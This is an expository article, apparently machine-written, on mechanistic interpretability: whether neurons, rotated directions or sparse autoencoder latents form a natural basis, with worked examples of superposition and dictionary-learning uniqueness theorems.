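# Neurons, Sparse Autoencoder Features and the Search for a Natural Basis in Neural Networks

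## Neurons, directions and what could make a basis natural

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. At each layer, the network's internal state is a list of numbers. Developers choose the training procedure, but training sets the strengths of the connections that produce these numbers, and the numbers come without labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they stand for.

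There are several ways to describe the same list of numbers. The simplest is to take one number at a time, each the output of one artificial neuron. Another is to look for patterns across many neurons. Researchers currently do this mostly with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. A few summary quantities might also explain most of the network's behaviour, much as temperature summarises the motion of the molecules in a gas. The search for a natural basis is the search for a reason to prefer one of these descriptions to the others. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) frame it as the question of how best to carve a network "at its joints".

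### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a small language model with a single layer. The model is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), it carries a list of 128 numbers called the residual stream, to which each part of the network adds its output. One of those parts, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, computes 512 weighted sums of the 128 numbers, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum separately, and adds weighted sums of the results back into the residual stream. Larger transformers repeat this step many times with longer lists, alternating it with attention layers, which carry information from one token to another.

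The 512 units in the middle are neurons in the strict sense, because each has its own nonlinearity. Their 512 outputs for one token form an activation vector, which is a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

A direction in that space is a vector of length one. To find how far an activation extends along a direction, we multiply each neuron's value by the matching entry of the direction and add up the products. Each neuron axis is a direction with a 1 in that neuron's entry and 0 everywhere else. Most other directions involve many neurons.

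A two-dimensional example shows why the choice of axes is a real question. Suppose a layer has two units, and for some input the first has the value 3 and the second the value 1, so the state is the point (3, 1). If we rotate the axes 45 degrees anticlockwise about the origin, the state's coordinates become (3 + 1)/√2, or about 2.83, on the first new axis and (1 − 3)/√2, or about −1.41, on the second. Its distance from the origin is still √10, and anyone who knows the angle can recover the 3 and the 1 exactly, so the two descriptions hold the same information. A layer that only forms weighted sums can work from either, given suitably adjusted weights.

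A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry. The most common textbook example, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to (3, 1) changes nothing, and turning the axes afterwards gives (2.83, −1.41) as before. Turning the axes first and then applying ReLU gives (2.83, 0), which is the point (2, 2) on the original axes, so the two units no longer differ. The order of the operations matters because ReLU works along one particular set of axes.

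*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that the only changes of coordinates that pass through ReLU are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), every permitted change for GELU and sigmoid, two other common nonlinearities, is also a reordering combined with a rescaling of individual units. Swapping two neurons therefore only changes their numbering, but blending them generally produces a different network.

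### Privileged bases

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. The hidden units of an MLP layer have one by construction. A privileged basis may encourage the network to align its representations with the neuron axes, but does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues consider such a basis the minimum requirement for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, and they usually use the word "neuron" only for directions in such a basis.

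The coordinates of the residual stream do not meet it, and a short calculation shows why. Write $x$ for the residual stream and

$$F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$$

for what an MLP layer adds to it, where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are tables of weights and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. Let $Q$ be a rotation and $Q^{\top}$ the rotation that undoes it. Replace $x$ with $Qx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$. The hidden units now receive $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}Qx$, which is the same $W_{\text{in}}x$ as before, and the layer adds $QF(x)$ to $Qx$. Every number in the residual stream is different, yet the nonlinearity operates on the same inputs and the model's final output is the same. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the rotation cancels before the nonlinearity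 and the output weights restore it afterwards. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) has both halves of the matter in one proof, which rotates the residual stream but only reorders the hidden units.

Most transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it. *QuaRot* (2024), a method that rotates language models so that they can run on 4-bit numbers, relies on a form of rescaling called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length. Rotation doesn't change the length, so the argument still holds. The older LayerNorm is a small exception because it also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction whose entries are all equal. Engineers can absorb that subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

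In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the rotation on a model with 200 million parameters. They multiplied a random rotation into every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The model's prediction error (a loss of about 3.02) barely changed. Training from a different random starting point changed it much more.

The same study also found that a few residual-stream coordinates take extreme values in ordinary trained transformers, which the calculation does not predict. Tim Dettmers had earlier reported values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. If the coordinates were arbitrary, large signals should spread thinly over all of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. They tentatively attributed the extreme values to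 Adam, the standard procedure for updating weights during training, which scales each weight's update by that weight's own history and so depends on the axes used to represent the weights. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, describes a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. Plain gradient descent arrives at the same model as without the rotation, but Adam arrives at a different one. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) uses a simpler mathematical model to make the same distinction between ordinary gradient descent and coordinate-by-coordinate methods such as Adam. A privileged basis can thus come from training as well as from the architecture.

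### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in Korean. The word has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last definition, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.

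A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In a distributed representation, each concept involves many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions in activation space, and that a feature's strength is how far the activation extends along its direction. An activation with two features present is then the sum of two vectors, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are represented this way, from a strong version, in which all are. The superposition hypothesis is that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, using directions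 that are not at right angles to one another.

### Sparse autoencoders and their dictionaries

If a layer does hold more features than it has dimensions, no set of axes can give each feature an axis of its own. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, drops that requirement. It learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder decides how strongly each direction is present, and its decoder adds the directions up. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, the encoder is

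$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big),$$

the decoder is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d,$$

and training lowers the average, over all the activation vectors in the training data, of the loss

$$\ell(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation vector with $n$ entries, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt version. The vector $\mathbf{f}$ holds the activations of the SAE's $m$ units, called latents, and ReLU keeps these activations from going below zero. Single entries of these vectors are written $x_j$, $\hat{x}_j$ and $f_i$. $W_e$ is the encoder's table of weights, with one row per latent, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ shifts the point at which each latent switches on. $W_d$ is the decoder's table, with one column per latent. Each column is that latent's direction,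 and the columns together are the dictionary. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset, $\mathbf{b}_d$, and the decoder adds it back.

The first sum in the loss is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second adds up the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The researchers set $\lambda$ by hand. A larger value means fewer active latents and usually a worse reconstruction. Each column of $W_d$ has length one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out that without this restriction, training could reduce the penalty simply by making the SAE's directions longer and its activations smaller.

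Sparse autoencoders vary in design. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for the encoder and decoder because they expected the direction that detects a feature to also be the one that defines it. Bricken and colleagues used separate weights and found that the two sets differed after training. The encoder weights of closely related latents had tilted apart, which kept the latents from activating on one another's features. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a common later form that drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations for each input.

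Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents for their 512 neurons, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. A dictionary with more members than the space has dimensions is overcomplete. The literature often calls such a set an "overcomplete basis", but it is not strictly a basis, because a basis gives every vector exactly one description. The state (3, 1) from the earlier example has more than one description if three directions are allowed: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). It is 3 times the first plus 1 times the second, and it is also 2 times the first plus 1.41 times the diagonal. Both descriptions rebuild the state exactly, so an SAE's preference between them depends on its penalty on activations. The activations add up to 4 in the first description and about 3.41 in the second, so the loss is lower for the second. An SAE's reconstruction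 is also only approximate, whereas a rotation of the axes loses nothing.

A latent is part of the SAE, and a feature is what the latent is supposed to represent in the network, so showing that a given latent corresponds to any feature requires further evidence. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a transcoder as a wide, sparsely active approximation of an MLP layer. A transcoder has the same sparse design as an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing the vector it receives.

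### Four senses of "natural"

Bricken and colleagues open their paper by calling the neuron "the most natural computational unit of the neural network", and say in the same sentence that it is not a natural unit for human understanding. They use "natural" in two different senses. Calling a basis or dictionary natural can mean at least four things, and the same one can be natural in one sense but not in another.

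The architecture may favour a set of axes. This can be tested by changing the coordinates, adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate, and comparing the outputs. The axes are natural in this sense if no adjustment restores the original function, as with a blend of MLP neurons, but not if the outputs stay the same, as they did when Elhage and colleagues rotated the residual stream. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, changed the nonlinearity instead, building activation functions that act along axes other than the neuron axes. In small image autoencoders, the activations clustered around the new axes after training and showed no alignment with the old ones. This is good evidence that the activation function can cause alignment, although the networks were very small and other likely influences were deliberately removed. How strongly large models favour their neuron axes has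 to be measured separately.

A description might instead be natural because independently trained systems keep arriving at it. To test this, one trains two networks from different random starting weights, feeds both the same inputs, and looks in the second network for a counterpart to each neuron or direction in the first. Finding counterparts that are active on the same inputs is evidence for the description, while finding only matches no better than randomly chosen directions is evidence against it. Angles between directions in the two networks can't be used for the comparison, since two residual streams may differ by an arbitrary rotation and neurons come in no particular order. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point to curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges and seem to appear in every sufficiently sophisticated vision model. Bricken and colleagues take the recurrence of their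 SAE features across models as a sign that the features have some existence beyond a single network. But networks may also agree for other reasons, such as shared training data.

Neither of these claims says that the network does anything with the directions in question. For that, one has to intervene. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, state the basic measurement as an indirect effect:

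$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z$ is the candidate neuron, direction or latent, and $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the probability of a certain next word. The candidate's value is $z_1$ in an ordinary run, and the experimenter sets it to $z_2$. For example, Cunningham and colleagues gave a model a sentence in which Alice hands a snack to someone, with Bob as the expected answer. They then overwrote some of the latents with values from the same sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob, and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards those for the altered sentence. A set of directions does well if a few small edits along them shift the behaviour as intended, and do so better than edits of the same size along arbitrary directions. Mueller and colleagues class SAEs on their own as correlational because an SAE learns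 to reproduce activations, and only an intervention can show whether the model relies on the latents it finds.

In the remaining sense, a basis is natural if its units match human concepts. Peng and colleagues define a concept as a characteristic that an input may or may not have and that one can describe in ordinary language. They call a unit interpretable if its values track the presence of a single concept. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with an automated procedure. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. One latent with the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while another, described as representing actions performed by a subject or object,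 scored −0.11. A low score is evidence against a match with human concepts, although the language model may have described the latent badly. It is not evidence against naturalness in the other three senses. For example, Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might have discovered a chemical structure that matters a great deal to its predictions and that no human yet understands.

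High scores also need a comparison, because people are good at finding themes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons in two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs. They did the same for random directions and found those images just as coherent. They visually inspected only the most strongly activating images, so their evidence doesn't show what a direction does on the rest. Like other older papers, theirs uses "natural basis" simply as a name for the neuron axes, which can confuse a modern reader. Its conclusion that the natural basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer means that the axes have no special match with human concepts, but doesn't dispute their place in the architecture.

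## The case that neurons are the wrong units

A neuron in an MLP layer need not stand for one concept, even though the architecture gives neurons a special place. The main argument that most neurons don't is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Because only a few of those concepts are present in any one input, a layer can represent each concept as a direction involving many neurons, with little confusion between them. Every neuron's response then mixes many concepts, so a single label will misdescribe much of what the neuron does.

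Elhage and colleagues illustrate the shortage of neurons with people who have only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's own authors. Language models have information about such people, although each presumably comes up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A layer seems unlikely to have enough neurons to reserve one for each of them. The example also shows how rarely most concepts appear in any given input. Both premises are plausible, but neither has been measured, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real model.

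The claim that spreading concepts out costs little rests on geometry. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. Reading the strength of one concept then picks up a small unwanted contribution, called interference, from every other concept that is active. These contributions add up, so the scheme works only while few concepts are active together. Elhage and colleagues borrow a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. If a layer stores $N$ features and each is active with probability $p$, the layer needs a number of dimensions of at least the order of

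$$N\,p\,\log(1/p).$$

The upper limit on features per dimension rises nearly sevenfold when features are active 0.1% of the time instead of 1%. A single network layer may stay well below this limit because it is a much weaker decoder than the algorithms used in compressed sensing.

### Distributed representations and mixed selectivity

The idea dates from the 1980s. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart contrasted distributed representations with local ones, in which each entity has its own unit.

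Their main example is the position of a dot on a plane. Suppose each unit covers its own small square, with no overlaps. A hundred units then form a 10 by 10 grid and can distinguish only ten positions along a side. Now suppose each unit covers a large circle that overlaps many others. The dot switches on a whole set of units, and the set changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of any circle. For a feature with $k$ adjustable properties, such as position and orientation, the accuracy of this code is

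$$a \propto n\,r^{\,k-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of units and $r$ is the radius of the region that each one covers. Doubling the radius makes the code for a feature with six properties 32 times as accurate, even though each unit has become vaguer. Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding.

Coarse coding breaks down when features are crowded together, because many different arrangements of features then activate the same units. Hinton and colleagues explain this in terms of information. A unit that is on half the time conveys one bit, while a unit that is on 1% of the time conveys only about 0.08 bits. Coarse coding helps when features are rare because it makes use of units that a local code would leave idle most of the time. If features are so common that local units would already be on half the time, coarse coding can only make the representation worse.

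In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) rejected on principle the hypothesis that each unit means roughly what a word means. He argued that units perform operations too simple to support complex thought if each one stands for a whole concept. He proposed instead that concepts are complex patterns over many units, though each unit could still have a finer-grained meaning. In one model of English verbs that he discusses, the word "go" is a large pattern over phonetic features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

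A distributed code in this sense does not require a shortage of units. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience in which four shapes each come in four colours. A local code needs 16 units, one for each combination. A code with separate units for each shape and each colour needs eight, and a binary code needs only four on-off units. Only the binary code has fewer units than the eight shapes and colours it represents. Even concepts spread over every neuron can be at right angles to one another, and rotating the axes would then give each concept its own axis, so a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition.

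Neuroscientists found mixing in biological neurons too. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues coined the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that encode combinations of variables during a complex task. The combinations are mostly nonlinear, and a simple task shows why that is useful. Suppose an animal sees one of two images, then sees either the same image or the other one. Let $s$ be 0 or 1 depending on which image came first, and let $t$ encode the second image in the same way. No weighted sum of $s$ and $t$ indicates whether the images differed, but $s + t - 2st$ equals 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't. A later neuron can therefore compute the answer as a weighted sum of its inputs if one of those inputs encodes the product $st$. According to *Neural population coding*, nonlinear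 mixtures generally give the population's activity more dimensions, which allows later brain areas to extract more kinds of information with weighted sums.

There is some evidence that animals rely on such codes. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports on mice that had to combine two cues to choose which way to turn. In the retrosplenial cortex, each cell carried 86% less information about the combination on trials where the mice chose wrongly. This is a correlation, but one we would expect if the choice depended on the mixed code. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes work in macaques in which researchers could separate signals for colour, motion and choice in the prefrontal population, although single neurons mixed them.

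Mixed selectivity also supports the conclusion that single neurons are the wrong units, but for almost the opposite reason to superposition. Superposition packs many features into few dimensions, while nonlinear mixing spreads a few variables over more dimensions than they need. Not all neurons mix variables, however. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes some prefrontal neurons that responded only to number or only to the decision, and others that responded to a mix. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, neurons' responses shifted from random nonlinear mixing towards a simpler, more structured code as the animals learned a task over several days.

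### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows how a layer can store more features than it has neurons. Take two neurons and three features, with the features along the directions

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ 0.87\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -0.87\right),$$

which are 120 degrees apart. For simplicity the two neurons can take negative values, so they are strictly coordinates with no nonlinearity of their own. If the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the neurons' values are

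$$h_1 = a_1 - \tfrac12 a_2 - \tfrac12 a_3, \qquad h_2 = 0.87\,(a_2 - a_3).$$

To read a feature, we measure how far the state extends along its direction and then apply ReLU. When feature 1 is present alone at strength 1, the state is (1, 0). The measurement is 1 for feature 1 and −1/2 for the other two, which ReLU changes to zero, so all three readouts are correct. When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the state is (1/2, 0.87), and the readout for each is 1/2 instead of 1.

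| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readouts after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neuron 1 reaches its highest value when feature 1 is present alone. Someone who looked only at the examples that activate it most strongly would call it a detector for feature 1 and miss that features 2 and 3 both lower its value by the same amount. Neuron 2 rises for feature 2, falls for feature 3 and has the same value for feature 1 as for an empty input. Intervening on a single neuron also affects more than one feature. Setting neuron 1 to zero erases feature 1, but it also reduces the readout of feature 2 or feature 3 from 1 to 0.75 when either is present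 alone.

Whether the scheme is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the others and always at strength 1. The squared error in the readouts is 0.5 when two features are present, 3 when all three are, and zero otherwise, so the average error is

$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12 + 3p^3 = 1.5\,p^2(1+p).$$

The obvious alternative is to give two features a neuron each and always guess the third's average value, which gives an error of $p(1-p)$. The triangle has the lower error whenever $p$ is below 1/3. Its error is about 1/65 of the alternative's at $p = 0.01$, but more than twice the alternative's at $p = 0.5$.

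### The toy models of superposition

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether ordinary training finds arrangements like this one. Their basic model squeezes a list of feature strengths $a$ into a smaller layer $h$ and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wa, \qquad a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. In the triangle above, the columns are $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ and the offsets $b$ are zero. The researchers generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the sum of $I_i(a_i - a_i')^2$ over features and inputs, where $I_i$ is the importance assigned to feature $i$. The researchers varied the sparsity and the importances, and also trained versions without the final ReLU.

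A network with two dimensions, trained on five features that were always active, stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. With 20 features and five dimensions, superposition began among the less important features and spread to the most important ones as sparsity rose. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

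The role of ReLU becomes clear from the error of the version without it, which behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2 .$$

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows whenever two directions overlap. Without a ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total. When only one feature is active, a final ReLU discards negative overlaps, so the triangle's overlaps of −1/2 add no error. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a positive overlap of about 0.31, which the network can cut off by learning a negative offset.

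The researchers trained ten networks to represent two features in one dimension at each combination of sparsity and importance. They found fairly sharp boundaries between ignoring the second feature, giving it the only dimension and storing both features in superposition. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. The Redwood team also found that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions.

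These networks have no privileged basis, since one can rotate the small layer freely, so they are not yet evidence about neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained the network on a task that needs it, computing the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons. Without superposition, each feature takes two neurons, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When features were always active, every neuron served a single feature. When each feature was active 10% of the time, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 1%, many neurons still served a single feature while others were highly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all were highly polysemantic.

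This is good evidence that training can produce polysemantic neurons for the reason the argument gives, but weaker evidence that those in large models arise the same way. The researchers chose the features in advance, and in most of the experiments the features were independent, which is unlikely in real data. When further experiments used features that never occurred together, the network tended to place them in opposite directions. That could help explain a neuron like the one Bricken and colleagues found, which responds to both Korean text and academic citations. Elhage and colleagues also note that neurons in the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, are more often polysemantic, as one would expect if those layers deal with rarer features. But they call it "very unclear" how far their results extend to real networks.

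### Random directions and rotated axes

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues questioned single neurons on different grounds, by comparing them with random directions in activation space. The digit images that most strongly activated one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those whose activations extended furthest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the space of activations as a whole, rather than the individual units, contains most of the semantic information.

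Their conclusion agrees with the superposition argument about neurons but not about directions. If each concept has its own direction, a random direction should usually mix many concepts, and its top images should look unrelated. They may resemble one another anyway because the images furthest along any direction lie close together in the network's space.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a measurement. They assembled images in which people had marked the pixels that belong to each of more than a thousand visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects such as lamps. They then treated each unit of an image classifier as a detector. Wherever the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, they counted it as marking that part of the image, and they compared the marked area $M$ with the area $L$ that people had labelled with a given concept:

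$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}.$$

The sums run over the whole set of images, so the score falls when the unit marks the wrong places or misses the right ones. A unit counted as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04. That is a loose standard, though Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds gave the same ranking of networks. To check the automatic labels, they asked people to judge those given to units whose meaning human raters had agreed on. In the final convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

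Bau and colleagues tested the axes using the 256 units of that layer in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations and counted how many different concepts had a detector. The rotated axes detected 80% fewer concepts than the original units. With partial rotations, the number fell as the angle grew. The rotation destroyed no information, because a network that undoes it classifies every image as before. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested.

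This is strong evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, at least in these image classifiers. It does not show that each neuron responds to a single feature, because the method uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. In Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value experiments, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary ones with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its primary feature, so it could be classed as a detector even if its weaker activations mixed several features. The rotation test also draws its alternative directions at random, so it does not compare neurons with the best available directions.

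### What a polysemantic neuron can still tell us

Responding to several concepts does not necessarily make a neuron a poor unit of analysis, though the case against neurons depends on that inference. In the three-feature example, neuron 1 is polysemantic because it responds to all three features. Yet if the features occur independently and equally often, its value has a correlation of 0.82 with the strength of feature 1, and no other direction in the layer has a higher one. The average absolute correlation with feature 1 for a direction chosen at random is about 0.52.

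The difference can be much larger in a layer of realistic size. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and spreads a concept equally over ten of them. The concept's direction then has an overlap of 0.32 with each of the ten, while its typical overlap with a random direction is about 0.04. Each of those neurons could also respond to dozens of other concepts and still be far more informative about this one than a random direction would be.

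Elhage and colleagues found a code of this kind in a smaller experiment with ten features and five ReLU neurons. When features were active no more than 4% of the time, every neuron in the best network was polysemantic, but each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. A feature could therefore be correctly described by its two neurons, even though no neuron could be correctly labelled with a single feature. The distributed-coding argument is thus a reason not to give neurons single labels, but it doesn't establish how many neurons a concept typically needs in a large model, or how much each of them reveals about it. Researchers returned to that comparison with random directions in the rotation tests of 2026, and whether sparse autoencoder latents do better than neurons is a further question.

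## The case that sparse dictionaries find the model's own features

If most concepts correspond to directions that involve many neurons, someone interpreting a network has infinitely many directions to choose from. Supporters of sparse autoencoders argue that the right directions can be identified from the activations. If a layer's activations are sums of a few directions from a fixed set, then under certain conditions only one such set can account for all of them, and a method that finds this set has found the network's own features. The mathematics is sound, but nobody has shown that a language model meets all the conditions, so the case also depends on experiments.

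### When the activations determine the dictionary

Write each activation vector as

$$x = Dz,$$

where each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature and $z$ lists the features' strengths. The vector $x$ has $n$ entries and $z$ has $m$, of which at most $k$ differ from zero. We observe many values of $x$ and want to work out both $z$ and $D$.

The easier problem is to find $z$ when we already know $D$. If there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many lists $z$ produce the same $x$, but it may be that only one of them is sparse. This depends on the spark of $D$, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent (so that one of them is a weighted sum of the others). *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical guarantee: a code with at most $k$ nonzero entries is unique if

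$$\operatorname{spark}(D) > 2k.$$

If two different such codes $z$ and $z'$ produced the same $x$, then $D(z - z')$ would be zero. But $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so $2k$ or fewer columns of $D$ would be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

The triangle of three features in two neurons has a spark of 3, so the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time. It fails for two because features 1 and 2, each at strength 1, produce the same state as feature 3 at strength −1. In $n$ dimensions the spark is at most $n + 1$, so the guarantee covers at most $n/2$ active features.

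According to *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), recovering $m$ features with high probability when $k$ are active at once requires at least on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. Elhage and colleagues borrowed the same limit, which is written here in terms of the number of active features. If we ignore the constant factor, 512 neurons could hold 4,096 features as long as no more than about 150 were active together.

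Finding $D$ as well is harder. Hillar and Sommer proved that it is possible in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). If $D$ satisfies the spark condition and the data contain enough different $k$-sparse codes, then any other dictionary $B$ that gives every $x$ a $k$-sparse code must have the form

$$B = DP\Lambda,$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $\Lambda$ multiplies each one by a nonzero number. The data thus determine the directions themselves, but not their order or scale. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the theorem to noisy data, where the recovered dictionary is close to the true one instead of identical. Nor do we need to know the number of features in advance. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a version that identifies the smallest set of features able to account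 for the data.

Hillar and Sommer's theorem uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ codes for $m$ features with $k$ active at a time. For 4,096 features with three active, that is about $4 \times 10^{20}$ codes, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors. The theorem shows that this many well-chosen codes are enough, but fewer might also be enough. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results that need far fewer samples, roughly $r\log r$ for $r$ directions, but they assume that the nonzero entries are random and the dictionary is not overcomplete.

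### Conditions that nobody has verified

The theorems assume that activations are sums of fixed directions. Klindt and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, Reizinger and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a network that reaches the lowest possible loss on a classification task represents the variables behind the data linearly. However, their theorem requires as many dimensions as variables, so it does not cover superposition. Second, in a small experiment with an image model, the representations of an elephant and of a pink ball added up to roughly the representation of a picture containing both. Over ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in the model's representations but not in the raw pixels.

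Nobody can check the spark of a model's true dictionary, because nobody knows that dictionary. Even for a learned dictionary, computing the spark is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast enough for large cases. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that satisfy such conditions. According to *Enforcing Orderedness*, an SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest activations would satisfy the spark condition if it reconstructed its data perfectly, but real SAEs have some reconstruction error.

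The requirement for varied codes looks even harder to meet. One set of conditions in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* requires at least $k + 1$ samples for every possible choice of $k$ directions. Language is unlikely to supply all of these samples, since a feature for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences would rarely be active on the same token. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still succeed when they aren't met. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

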